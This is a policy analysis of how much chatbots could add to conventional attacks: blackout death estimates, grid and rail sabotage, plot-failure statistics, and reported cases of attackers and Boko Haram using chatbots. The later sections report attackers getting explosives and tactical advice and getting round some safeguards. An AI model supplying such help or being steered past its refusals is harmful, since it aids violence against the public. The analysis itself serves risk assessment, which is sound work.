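The nearest experiment is Anthropic's Project Fetch, published in November 2025, in which two teams of four employees without robotics experience tried to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's model, completed seven of eight tasks, while the other team completed six and took about twice as long on average. Two teams are too few to measure uplift precisely, and neither had to arm the robot or hide what they were doing. Still, the result is a reason to test whether chatbots help people use drones, rather than assume that they can't help with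 hardware.

Most of these changes would come well before the autonomous swarms in Meta's framework, while a person still chooses the target.

### How many people a blackout kills

Deaths from sabotage are hard to count. A blackout can kill by stopping a home oxygen machine, delaying an ambulance or leading a family to run a generator indoors, but a doctor may record only a heart attack or carbon monoxide poisoning. Researchers therefore estimate *excess mortality*, the number of deaths minus the number expected without the event.

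The best recent case is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. It was a technical failure, not an attack, but people who depend on electricity face many of the same dangers either way. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight people died from fires or fumes from makeshift lighting, heating and power.

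*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 extra deaths over the day of the blackout and the next two days, about 24 times the official figure. The plausible range is wide, from 28 to 300. The estimate compares actual deaths with the number expected without the blackout, which was predicted from daily deaths between 2010 and 2024. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the 167 extra deaths. Portugal had no clear increase over the same three days.

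Over the full week, the estimate for Spain falls to 72 excess deaths, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, so fewer died later in the week. Alternatively, the blackout's effect may be hard to detect once the count includes several ordinary days. If the first explanation is right, many of the blackout's victims lost a few days of life, which is a different kind of harm from a bomb that kills a 30-year-old.

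*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier, more cautious estimate of 147 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days. Its range includes zero, and 11 of the other 161 three-day periods examined (about 7%) had a higher excess without any blackout. Both teams used Spanish death records, so their similar totals are not two independent confirmations.

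The August 2003 blackout in New York had a clearer effect. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a research review, cites an estimate of about 90 extra deaths in the city, a rise of 28%. That is more than ten times the percentage increase in Spain. The weather may explain some of the difference, because New York was hot and Spain was mild. The length of a blackout also matters, as does the time of year, since a winter blackout leaves people without heating.

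These estimates suggest how large an outage would have to be to kill 50 people, the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework and in the state laws. About 8 million people lived in New York in 2003, so at the city's death rate an outage would need to affect around 4.4 million people. At Spain's three-day death rate, a ten-hour outage would need to affect about 14 million. A longer outage or worse weather would lower both numbers.

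The economic damage from these blackouts is much easier to establish. Spain's main employers' association put the cost there at about €1.6 billion. For the 2003 blackout, the official American and Canadian inquiry cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States alone. Both blackouts would exceed the governance framework's other threshold, $1 billion of damage, however many people died, but they fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions.

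### Deliberate attacks on power supplies and railways

A deliberate attack can cause an even larger blackout than these accidents did. In January 2015, militants attacked transmission lines in Pakistan's Balochistan province, and about 140 million people across the country lost power. Recent attacks in the United States and Germany were far smaller. In December 2022, somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for four days. An 87-year-old woman who relied on oxygen died during the outage, and the state medical examiner later ruled her death a homicide.

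An arson attack in Berlin on 3 January 2026 left around 100,000 people, over 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes without power, according to Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*. The power cut was the city's longest since 1945. German soldiers helped with the relief effort, and the last homes got their electricity back on 7 January.

A far-left group called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and said it was targeting the fossil fuel industry. It also apologised to the area's less affluent residents (DW, 2026). The group does not appear to have been trying to kill people, but federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

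There appears to be no official count of deaths from the Berlin blackout, and a statistical estimate probably couldn't determine the number. At Germany's normal death rate, about 13 of 100,000 people die in any four days. If deaths had risen by the same proportion as in New York, there would have been about four more, which is within the ordinary variation for a group that small. If they had risen by the same proportion as in Spain, there would have been less than one more.

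But four extra deaths would still matter, especially in care homes. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that deaths within a week were roughly 25% higher in Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma than in those that didn't. Berlin's care homes may have done better because the city could evacuate residents to places that still had electricity, which would be much harder in a national blackout.

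Railway sabotage can kill people much more directly. In May 2010, saboteurs damaged a track in West Bengal, India. The Jnaneswari Express, a passenger train, derailed, and a goods train then hit it. The crash killed about 148 people, nearly as many as the Oklahoma City bombing. Indian investigators blamed a group linked to Maoist insurgents.

In November 2025, saboteurs used an explosive on a Polish railway line. Poland's government blamed Russian intelligence. Nobody died, but many people might have if a crowded train had derailed. The toll of a railway attack depends heavily on luck, so a record of near misses can make the danger look smaller than it is.

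### The same outage by a different route

A model's help with blacking out a city may fall under a cyber threshold if the attacker uses hacking. No threshold covers that help if the attacker uses a rifle or a drone, even though the blackout is just as dangerous to a patient who depends on an oxygen machine.

The table sets the best-known outage caused by hackers beside the attacks in North Carolina and Berlin and the two accidental blackouts.

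| Outage | Cause | Cut off | Duration | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Canada, 2003 | Accident | About 50 million people | About a day in New York, longer in some places | About 90 extra in New York |
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | Hacking | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | None known |
| North Carolina, 2022 | Gunfire | About 45,000 customers | Up to four days | One ruled a homicide |
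| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Accident | More than 50 million people | About ten hours | Eight official, about 167 extra in Spain over three days |
| Berlin, 2026 | Arson | About 45,000 households | Up to four days | No known count |

The cyberattack in Ukraine, which the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence, cut off five times as many customers as the Berlin arson, but the outage was much shorter. Measured in customer-hours without power, the Berlin attack did more damage. The Ukrainian total was at most 1.35 million customer-hours. In Berlin, about 24,700 households were still cut off on the Tuesday after Saturday's attack, according to DW (2026), and those households alone had lost about 1.8 million household-hours by then.

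This was partly because the hackers had mostly switched equipment off, and Ukrainian engineers could go to the sites and switch it back on. Burned or broken equipment needs repair or replacement. In principle, hackers can also damage equipment, which would remove that difference.

The argument for treating hacking as the greater danger therefore rests mainly on what it could do in future. An intruder who gets into software that many power companies share might cut off several regions at once. The effects of a physical attack can also spread far beyond the damaged equipment, as they did in Pakistan. Where the damage stays local, though, cutting off 4.4 million people would take about 44 simultaneous attacks the size of Berlin's. Perhaps fewer attacks would be enough, since the outages would last longer, but they would still require an organisation rather than a couple of people with a grudge.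 Scale is a reason to rank hacking higher, but how strong a reason depends on how well a grid contains local damage.

Remoteness is a more dependable reason, because a hacker can work from a country that will never extradite them, while a saboteur has to travel to the site and may be identified by a witness, phone records or camera footage of a vehicle. American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020 over attacks that included those on Ukraine's power grid, but had little prospect of putting them on trial. Drones reduce this difference because the operator can stand well away from the target, though usually still in the same country and within reach of its police.

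The case from repeatability is more mixed. A hacker can copy a working program with almost no effort, whereas each physical attack requires another trip and risks arrest again. But once defenders understand an intrusion, they can often close the same gap everywhere within weeks, and they can't fence, guard or bury a whole electricity network that quickly. In Berlin, an arson attack cut power to about 50,000 customers in September 2025, and another caused an outage in a different district four months later.

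AI developers have another reason to focus on hacking, which is easier to test than physical sabotage. A model can carry out much of a hack by itself, and developers can test this in a simulated network before release. A model can't physically attack a substation, so testers would have to grade its advice, which is slower and leaves more room for dispute about how much difference the advice would have made.

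Together these are reasonable grounds for testing hacking first and setting stricter safeguards for it, but not for ignoring physical attacks altogether. Drones in particular give saboteurs some of the distance and safety that hackers have. Cyber safeguards could also lead a determined user to ask how to cause the same blackout by physical sabotage.

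## How much AI could add to a conventional attack

A chatbot makes an attack more likely to succeed only if it supplies something the attacker lacks. Most known plots in the United States fail because the police find out about them, and far fewer because the plotters make a technical mistake, which limits how much better advice could help. But lone attackers have killed surprisingly few people with bombs, and if poor technical knowledge is part of the reason, AI could make them more dangerous.

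### Where plots stop

A list of completed attacks can't show what stopped other plots. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley use the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail through police action or other causes. Counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, according to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023).

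START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) records how far 121 plots from 1993 to 2017 got. The table covers the 114 plots with enough information. Its last column counts the plots that were discovered when the plotters first told somebody what they intended.

| Furthest stage reached | Plots | Discovered when plotters communicated their intent |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating intent | 14 | 13 |
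| Acquiring the means | 30 | 21 |
| Practice and training | 2 | 1 |
| Plan laid out | 26 | 14 |
| Implementation | 42 | 12 |
| Total | 114 | 61 |

Plots don't always pass through these stages in order. Of the 42 plots that reached implementation, 30 were discovered only at that stage. Investigators had known about the other 12 from the start, and most of those were stings in which undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the plotter to use them.

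More than half of these plots were therefore in trouble at the first stage, *intent*, before technical knowledge mattered. Lone attackers also often give themselves away. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) studied 120 European cases from 2000 to 2014 and found that 46% of the perpetrators revealed their extreme views, their intentions or some details of the attack in advance. A chatbot can't undo these disclosures. It might encourage someone who is already thinking about violence, but that is a different kind of harm from technical help.

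*Planning* means choosing a method, a time and a place. Most of the information is already public, and few plots seem to fail because the plotter couldn't find out when an event was taking place. A chatbot therefore mainly saves time, and its answers can be wrong.

At the *acquisition* stage, the usual obstacles are sellers who ask questions, criminals who don't trust strangers, and informants. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had earlier gone to Prague to buy weapons from organised criminals and failed. Chatham House (2016) lists that trip among the things that risked exposing him, and attributes his eventual success to organisation, discipline and patience, which most lone attackers lack. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) examined 110 federal bomb cases from 2009 to 2024. In 38 of them, the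 accused had acquired materials but had not got far enough to show how they meant to deliver a bomb.

A lack of knowledge matters most during preparation, when an attacker has to turn materials into something that works. Two people with the same instructions can get very different results. This applies to bombs, armed drones and some kinds of sabotage, but hardly at all to attacks with knives or vehicles.

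A chatbot's advice can add little by the *execution* stage. The outcome depends on the attacker's nerve, on guards and bystanders, and on the quality of the earlier work. Mistakes made during preparation often become apparent at this stage, when a device fails to go off.

### Vehicle attacks and the weapon already at hand

Anyone who can drive already has most of the knowledge needed to attack a crowd with a vehicle. Simcox (2017) reviewed 142 Islamist plots against 15 European countries over 29 months. Explosives were the most popular method and especially lethal. Attacks with knives and other edged weapons were very hard to stop. Vehicle attacks were lethal and hard to stop, even though most of the plotters had no terrorist training.

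The man who drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans in January 2025 had also planned to use homemade bombs, which investigators found in the truck and nearby. The bombs killed nobody, so the plan failed only in the part that required special knowledge.

A would-be killer who can't make a bomb has other options, such as driving into a crowd, so counting every victim of an AI-assisted bombing would overstate the AI's effect. Suppose a man builds a bomb with AI assistance and kills 20 people, but would otherwise have killed 12 with a vehicle. The AI's contribution is eight deaths. If he would otherwise have given up, it is all 20. Nobody knows how often attackers would switch methods or give up. For those who want to destroy a building or survive the attack, a car is a poor substitute for a bomb.

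### Why the effect may be small

Extremists printed bomb-making instructions in the twentieth century and later put them online, so a model that repeats them adds little. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it is sound when applied to the text of the instructions.

Instructions are also only part of what a bomber needs. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that people can write down as explicit steps, from *mētis*, practical know-how that they gain by doing the thing themselves, often in one particular place. Kenney argues that the internet spreads *techne* well but is not much use for *mētis*.

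The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) applies the distinction to two British plots. In 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. Two years earlier, petty criminals had carried out the London transport bombings, which killed 56 people, including the four bombers. The doctors were far better educated, but two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, and all four knew how to move around Britain and obtain what they needed without attracting police attention.

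Practice puts plotters at risk of detection, because neighbours or the police could notice any test. The National Institute of Justice article describes training courses that stayed secret by letting students fire weapons or set off explosives only on the last day, which left them little chance to practise. Plotters who practise less make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes also alert the police.

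Islamic State had much more freedom to experiment, but it also relied on skilled people. Its engineers in Iraq and Syria improved their car bombs by trial and error. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the quality of these weapons fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had been killed. Whatever the group had written down didn't make up for losing them.

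The need for materials and contacts also limits how much AI could add. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 got their explosives through a former miner, whom they reached through a drug dealer. A chatbot can't replace contacts like these. In countries where sellers have to control or report certain sales, a plotter with perfect instructions still has to buy materials from people who may report him to the police.

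Above all, few people want to carry out such attacks. The 110 American cases average about seven a year in a country of more than 330 million people. A tool that makes bomb-making easier affects only people who want to bomb someone, and it's hard to say how many of them lack only the knowledge.

Those who do attack tend to prefer simple methods. CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* finds that most lone attackers there use knives, vehicles or firearms. In the cases that Ellis and colleagues studied, firearms caused 89% of deaths and explosives only 4%. Cheap, reliable weapons usually serve terrorists better than sophisticated ones. No terrorist organisation is known to have carried out a destructive cyberattack, although politicians warned repeatedly in the 2000s and 2010s that terrorists would launch crippling cyberattacks or use weapons of mass destruction. Attackers with knives and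 vehicles, meanwhile, have killed hundreds of people. Governments that spend heavily on preventing an imagined AI-assisted attack may therefore have less money and attention for preventing ordinary ones.

Broekaert and Clarke reach a fairly similar judgement about Islamic State. They think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but has only a moderate effect on the likely ones, including the planning of ordinary attacks. They found that the group's supporters had mostly used AI for propaganda and translation, and saw little proof that this had brought in larger audiences or more recruits. The advice on AI in one of the group's magazines was shallow.

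### Why it may be larger

Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that better access to information can overcome both. The American records seem to contradict him. START found that something went wrong on the plotters' own side, whether a mechanical mistake or a change of mind, in only 16 of 121 plots. Police and other outsiders at least partly foiled 82% of all the plots.

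Benda and Doctor report similar proportions for bomb cases. The authorities foiled 80% of the plots, about 9% failed for technical or operational reasons, and about 11% succeeded. That is roughly 88 foiled plots, ten failures and 12 successes.

But Brobst's claim holds up much better for the plots that the police didn't stop. Of about 22 such plots, nearly half failed because of the bombers' own errors. If a chatbot had corrected the errors in all ten, the number of successful attacks would have risen from 12 to 22, an increase of more than 80%. The success rate across all plots, including those the police stopped, would have risen by only nine percentage points, from 11% to 20%.

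This is an upper limit for those ten cases, since no adviser prevents every mistake. It may also leave some cases out, because court records cover only people whom prosecutors charged. A bomber who died in the attack might not appear, and neither would someone who read a set of instructions, failed to understand them and gave up. Nobody has counted the people in this second group, who are the ones a tutor would help most.

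Unlike the manuals Kenney wrote about, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, explain a step in simpler words and suggest why something went wrong. That puts it somewhere between a book and an instructor. It still can't give anyone manual skill or experience, and a confident but wrong answer could hurt the person who relies on it. Kenney's evidence is too old to show how much of *mētis* a chatbot can replace, so experiments will have to test that.

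Some of what he calls *mētis* has little to do with weapons. Two of the September 11 hijackers were experienced fighters whom al-Qaeda had first chosen as pilots. They struggled to learn English and needed help even to rent a flat in California, so men who had lived in Germany for years became the pilots instead. A chatbot can now translate a lease or coach a newcomer through dealing with a landlord. Translation could also help a group that already has a weapon and lacks only the information to use it. Brobst imagines militants in Africa who capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and use AI to translate the manual into their own language.

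AI could also help a plotter prepare faster, which would leave the police less time to discover the plot. As a hypothetical example, if the police had a 10% chance of discovering a plot each week, a plot that took ten weeks would have about a 35% chance of going undetected. If AI cut the preparation to seven weeks, the chance would rise to about 48%. The benefit is smaller if the plotter spends most of those weeks earning money or waiting for deliveries, which AI can't speed up. Speed also doesn't help the many plotters who give themselves away at the start.

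Plotters might give themselves away less often if they asked AI instead of a person. Nearly two-thirds of the foiled plots in START's data were stopped mainly through surveillance or an informant, and both depend largely on plotters communicating with other people. Lone wolves, who acted without outside guidance or face-to-face contact with supporters, were behind only 14% of the plots. But 63% of the confirmed or possible lone wolves had at least some success, partly because many of them chose guns, which fail less often than bombs.

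Islamic State has used "virtual planners", members who coach attackers over the internet. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots may increasingly take over this role. An intelligence agency could intercept each message an attacker sends to a human planner, and the planner could be an undercover officer. A company that runs a commercial chatbot may also report the conversation, but using a private copy of an open-weight model removes that risk.

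Broekaert and Clarke also warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time. They say terrorists often use a technology badly at first, then refine it and improve quickly. Some analysts dismissed early warnings about terrorists' drones because they pictured large military aircraft, while Islamic State was adapting small commercial drones. By the same logic, clumsy early use of chatbots is only weak evidence about how attackers will use them in five years.

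American bomb cases rose to 16 in 2024, the highest number in the data and about three times the 2023 figure. It would be a mistake to attribute that rise to chatbots. The count varies widely from year to year, with 11 cases in 2019 and only two in 2022, and Benda and Doctor link much of the change in the threat to the sharing of techniques online, which began long before chatbots.

### Brobst's two comparisons

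Brobst compares two pairs of attacks to show how much information can matter. He asks what would happen if attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing became as effective as the Oklahoma City bombing, and if attacks like the San Bernardino shooting became as complex as the Paris attacks of November 2015. He attributes the gap within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. The death tolls in the table are his figures.

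| Attack | Deaths | Attackers | Background | Main weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | 5 | Two brothers | No military training | Small bombs that they carried by hand |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | Two main conspirators | Both former soldiers | Truck bomb |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | 14 | Married couple | No known military training | Guns |
| Paris, 2015 | 130 | About ten, with support from Islamic State | Several had been with the group in Syria | Guns and suicide vests |

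The Boston and Oklahoma City bombings involved the same number of people, so group size can't explain the gap in deaths. Knowledge may well be part of the explanation, because a large truck bomb is harder to build than a small device. But Brobst writes that the Oklahoma City bombers learned from their military training as well as from manuals and a novel. Anyone could buy the manuals and the novel. The Boston brothers had no army experience, but they had the internet, which the Oklahoma City bombers hardly had. If easy access to instructions were the main factor, the 2013 Boston attack should have been the deadlier one.

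The two pairs of men also had different aims. In Boston, the brothers carried their bombs into a crowd on foot, while the Oklahoma City bombers targeted a federal building. A chatbot could have given the brothers excellent technical advice without making them want to build a truck bomb, or making it easier to buy thousands of pounds of material from suppliers who had been on guard since 1995.

In the second pair, the number of attackers explains much of the difference. The Paris attackers killed about nine times as many people as the San Bernardino couple, but there were about five times as many of them. That is roughly 13 deaths per attacker in Paris and seven in San Bernardino, a less than twofold difference. Training and weapons could account for all of the rest. In the European data, lone attackers with military training or experience made up 19% of perpetrators and caused 29% of deaths,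 so on average they killed about 1.7 times as many people as attackers without either.

RAN (2021) notes that lone-actor attacks fail more often or kill fewer people than group attacks, partly because lone attackers have fewer resources. AI could help a group coordinate, but it can't provide willing accomplices or a foreign organisation with money, safe houses and combat veterans.

One detail of the San Bernardino attack does support Brobst. The couple left homemade bombs at the scene that never exploded. Better advice might have made them work, and the death toll could have been considerably higher without any extra people or training. It is more realistic to expect AI to help in this way than to make a couple with rifles as capable as the Paris cell. This also fits the ten technical failures among the American bomb cases.

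### Turning small changes into deaths

A simple formula helps to show what such changes would mean:

deaths a year = attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt a conventional attack, 30% of them succeed, and each successful attack kills an average of five people, for a total of 300 deaths. If AI raised the success rate to 40% and the average toll to six, the total would be 200 × 0.4 × 6 = 480 deaths, an increase of 180.

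Together, these two modest-looking changes would add 180 deaths. The higher chance of success would add 100 on its own, and the higher toll per success would add 60. The other 20 arise because the extra successful attacks would also be deadlier. If AI also encouraged 10% more people to try, total deaths would reach 528.

Real figures for lone attackers are lower than those in the invented example. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* covers 923 incidents from 2010 to 2024, or about 62 a year. About 28% of them killed somebody, and the average across all incidents was one death, which implies about 3.7 deaths per fatal incident. The formula gives around 63 deaths a year, and the same 60% increase would add about 38. Even that is probably too high, because the incidents aren't limited to bombings, and AI would add little to a knife attack.

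Averages can also hide the most important change. In the invented example, there are 60 successful attacks before AI makes any difference. If AI helped one of those attackers kill 168 people instead of five, the yearly death toll would rise by 163, almost as much as from all the small improvements combined. A company would therefore want to know whether its model makes very large bombings more likely.

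The same sum makes a comparison with a pandemic possible. An extra 180 deaths a year equals the expected toll from a 0.018% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people:

180 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00018 = 0.018%

That is about 1 in 5,600. The pandemic is a greater danger on average than the conventional attacks only if AI adds more than this to the yearly chance of such an event. With the 38 extra deaths based on HSToday's figures, the threshold falls to about 1 in 27,000.

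No test can show that a capable model adds less than 1 in 5,600 to the yearly risk of a man-made pandemic, so a reader can accept these figures and still want companies to put biological risks first.

The opposing argument is that nobody can show the added pandemic risk is *above* 1 in 5,600 either, whereas researchers could estimate how much a model improves a beginner's chances with a bomb. The formula also compares the total harm from each danger, while a company has to decide where its next safeguard would do the most good. Suppose a company has already spent heavily on biological risks, so another year of the same work would lower the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, saving ten lives a year on average. If the same effort prevented a tenth of the 180 extra deaths from conventional attacks, it would save 18.

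The formula gives much less support to a special threshold for chemical weapons. To match 180 extra deaths a year, AI would have to cause about 13 additional attacks as deadly as the Tokyo sarin attack each year. Outside Syria and Iraq, terrorists have carried out one attack on that scale in the past three decades or so.

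## Recorded cases of AI use in attack planning

Police and researchers have reported dozens of cases in which someone used a chatbot while preparing an attack. These cases are good evidence that attackers use chatbots, but not that chatbots made the attacks deadlier. In Europe and North America, the two best-documented bombings killed only the bombers, and most of the known deaths came from a shooting.

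### The ICCT count

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* by Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova. They looked for violent plots in Europe and North America in which terrorists or extremists had used generative AI operationally, excluding people who had only used it to make or spread propaganda. They identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025 and analysed twelve.

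The twelve plots involved 15 people, so at least nine plots had only one known participant. Six plots ended in attacks, which killed 12 people and injured at least 46. The authorities foiled the other six.

These totals combine bombings, shootings and stabbings. The table lists four well-known attacks from the same regions and period. The deaths exclude the attackers.

| Attack | Method | Killed | Injured | Reported use of a chatbot |
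|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Exploding vehicle | 0 | 7 | Questions about explosives and avoiding the police |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | 0 | 4 | Research on explosives |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife | 0 | 3 | Work on a manifesto and a plan |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Gun | 8 | 27 | Questions about gun violence |

Bombs caused few of the 12 deaths in ICCT's count, whether or not that count includes attackers. The attackers died in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge. If ICCT includes all four attacks and counts dead attackers, the four attacks account for 11 of the 12 deaths and 41 of the injuries. If it leaves attackers out, Tumbler Ridge still accounts for eight deaths, and the other five attacks account for the remaining four.

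Euronews (2026) reported that the Tumbler Ridge school shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, but OpenAI has confirmed less than that. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* (2026), the company had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, later discussed the case at the public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport, England. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that OpenAI suspended the account over repeated questions about gun violence, but Fishman said the company had not identified credible and imminent planning. The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role.

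ASIS International reports that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and an attack plan with a chatbot, then stabbed three classmates. Technical help matters little in a knife attack, so if the chatbot made a difference, it was probably by helping him organise his thoughts or keeping him interested in the idea.

Even less is known about some of the foiled plots. Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 over a suspected school attack and alleged that he had used AI in its "potential planning". French investigators made a similar allegation about a 27-year-old man arrested in May over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. Neither statement includes what the suspect asked or what answer he received.

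### Two bombings in the United States

On 1 January 2025, an active-duty American soldier parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and fuel outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries, and the blast did little damage to the hotel.

Police released questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

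The logs show that he asked the questions, but not that the answers changed what he built. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes him as a decorated Special Forces soldier, so he had far more training than the beginners a chatbot might help most. The FBI said the explosion appeared to be the suicide of a combat veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder, so a researcher who counts only terrorism could reasonably leave the case out.

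The bombing in Palm Springs, California, was a much clearer case of terrorism. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic there, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said he targeted the clinic because he believed people should not have children. In June, federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying large amounts of a chemical for the bomb.

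The criminal complaint cites records from an AI chat application, which officials did not name. According to the FBI, the records show that the bomber researched in January how to make powerful explosions, a few days before the alleged accomplice came to stay with him.

This is fairly direct evidence of use because it comes from records rather than memory. But the authorities do not appear to have published the full conversation. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the advice was correct, whether the bomber followed it, or whether a search engine would have given him the same information. The published evidence is consistent with the chatbot only saving him a few hours of reading, but also with it correcting a mistake that would have ruined the bomb.

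He also had nearly four months between that research and the attack, and investigators believe he had a partner who provided material and joined him in experiments. The alleged partner died in federal custody in June 2025, so prosecutors never had to prove their account of either man's actions at trial.

### A camera in New Orleans

The New Orleans truck attack took place a few hours before the Las Vegas explosion. The FBI said the driver had recorded the area with Meta smart glasses while riding a bicycle on an earlier visit. He wore the glasses during the attack but did not use them to livestream it.

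The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) covers a report in which the Middle East Media Research Institute, a monitoring group, includes the New Orleans attack in its discussion of AI and terrorism. The attacker recorded streets with glasses that have a built-in AI assistant, but the FBI described only the use of their camera. An ordinary phone could have recorded the same streets, though less discreetly. There is no public evidence that a chatbot gave the attacker any advice.

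The classification makes a large difference to the death toll. ICCT's total of 12 deaths can't include the New Orleans attack, which killed 14 people. Adding it would raise the total to 26, and more than half of those deaths would come from an attack in which nobody has shown that AI played a part.

### Seventy deaths and a car bomb in Delhi

Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with technology companies to stop terrorists from using their services, counted many more cases. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the group identified 30 cases worldwide, in which more than 70 people died. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools.

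One was a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. It killed at least a dozen people, about as many as all six completed attacks in ICCT's count combined. According to Tech Against Terrorism, the plot was linked to a group aligned with al-Qaeda, whose "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device.

Among the publicly known cases, the Delhi attack comes closest to a deadly vehicle bomb built with a chatbot's help. However, the engineer also had YouTube videos to learn from, and the group had material as well as information. On the day of the explosion, Indian police announced that they had seized about 2,900 kilograms of bomb-making material from a network that investigators later connected to the attack. ChatGPT may have been essential if it solved a problem that the videos didn't cover, but it added nothing to the death toll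 if the engineer could have learned everything he needed from them.

The figure of 70 therefore counts people who died in attacks with some reported link to AI. Head Topics makes the stronger claim that AI "directly assisted" the plots that caused these deaths. The total counts every death equally, whether the attacker asked AI for help with a bomb or, as the inquiry heard about the Finnish case, for a map of the school.

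### What former Boko Haram members described

All these cases concern individuals or small cells. The main evidence about a large armed group comes from *God has helped us, and so will AI* (2026), a study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the interviews were face to face and covered both of the movement's main factions.

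In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, but the events they describe are older. Members said they began using AI in 2023, and ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Their accounts therefore concern earlier safeguards and much weaker models than those available now.

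The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and said both factions had set up dedicated AI units, as The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports. Fighters took their questions to these units, which had paid subscriptions. The answers reportedly helped the group to:

- operate captured weapons and find faults in them
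- make bombs more powerful and arm drones
- plan raids and watch enemy forces
- study attacks that had failed
- hide its own communications and movements

Some of the advice concerned tactics rather than weapons. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* quotes a former member who said the group used to send 200 fighters and lose 60, but learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. When Nigerian forces dug trenches around their bases, a chatbot reportedly taught fighters how to jump them on motorcycles. A company's filters would probably miss that conversation because ordinary motorcyclists also ask about jumps.

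"Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." If he was right, chatbots had replaced some of the practical experience that Kenney thought people could not get from the internet. But this was his impression, and the study does not compare devices the group built with and without AI.

Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviews the 93-page study and finds no forensic evidence, platform records or other technical data linking the group to the chatbots. Many of the study's central claims rest on interviews that nobody could independently verify. Juelich acknowledges this and cautions that the study can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's operations.

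The number of interviewees makes a wholly invented story unlikely. Juelich also spoke to people about twice each on average, so she had a chance to notice if their accounts changed. Repeated accounts are less useful for checking details, because members of the same unit may have heard the same success stories. Former members of an armed group may also exaggerate its abilities, play down their own part, or remember a striking answer better than the useless ones.

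One former member claimed there was nothing the group "haven't received an answer on". ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users got round "some safeguards", but ICCT cites the study as showing how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". The interviews support Juelich's more limited claim, since they don't include records of how often the chatbots refused.

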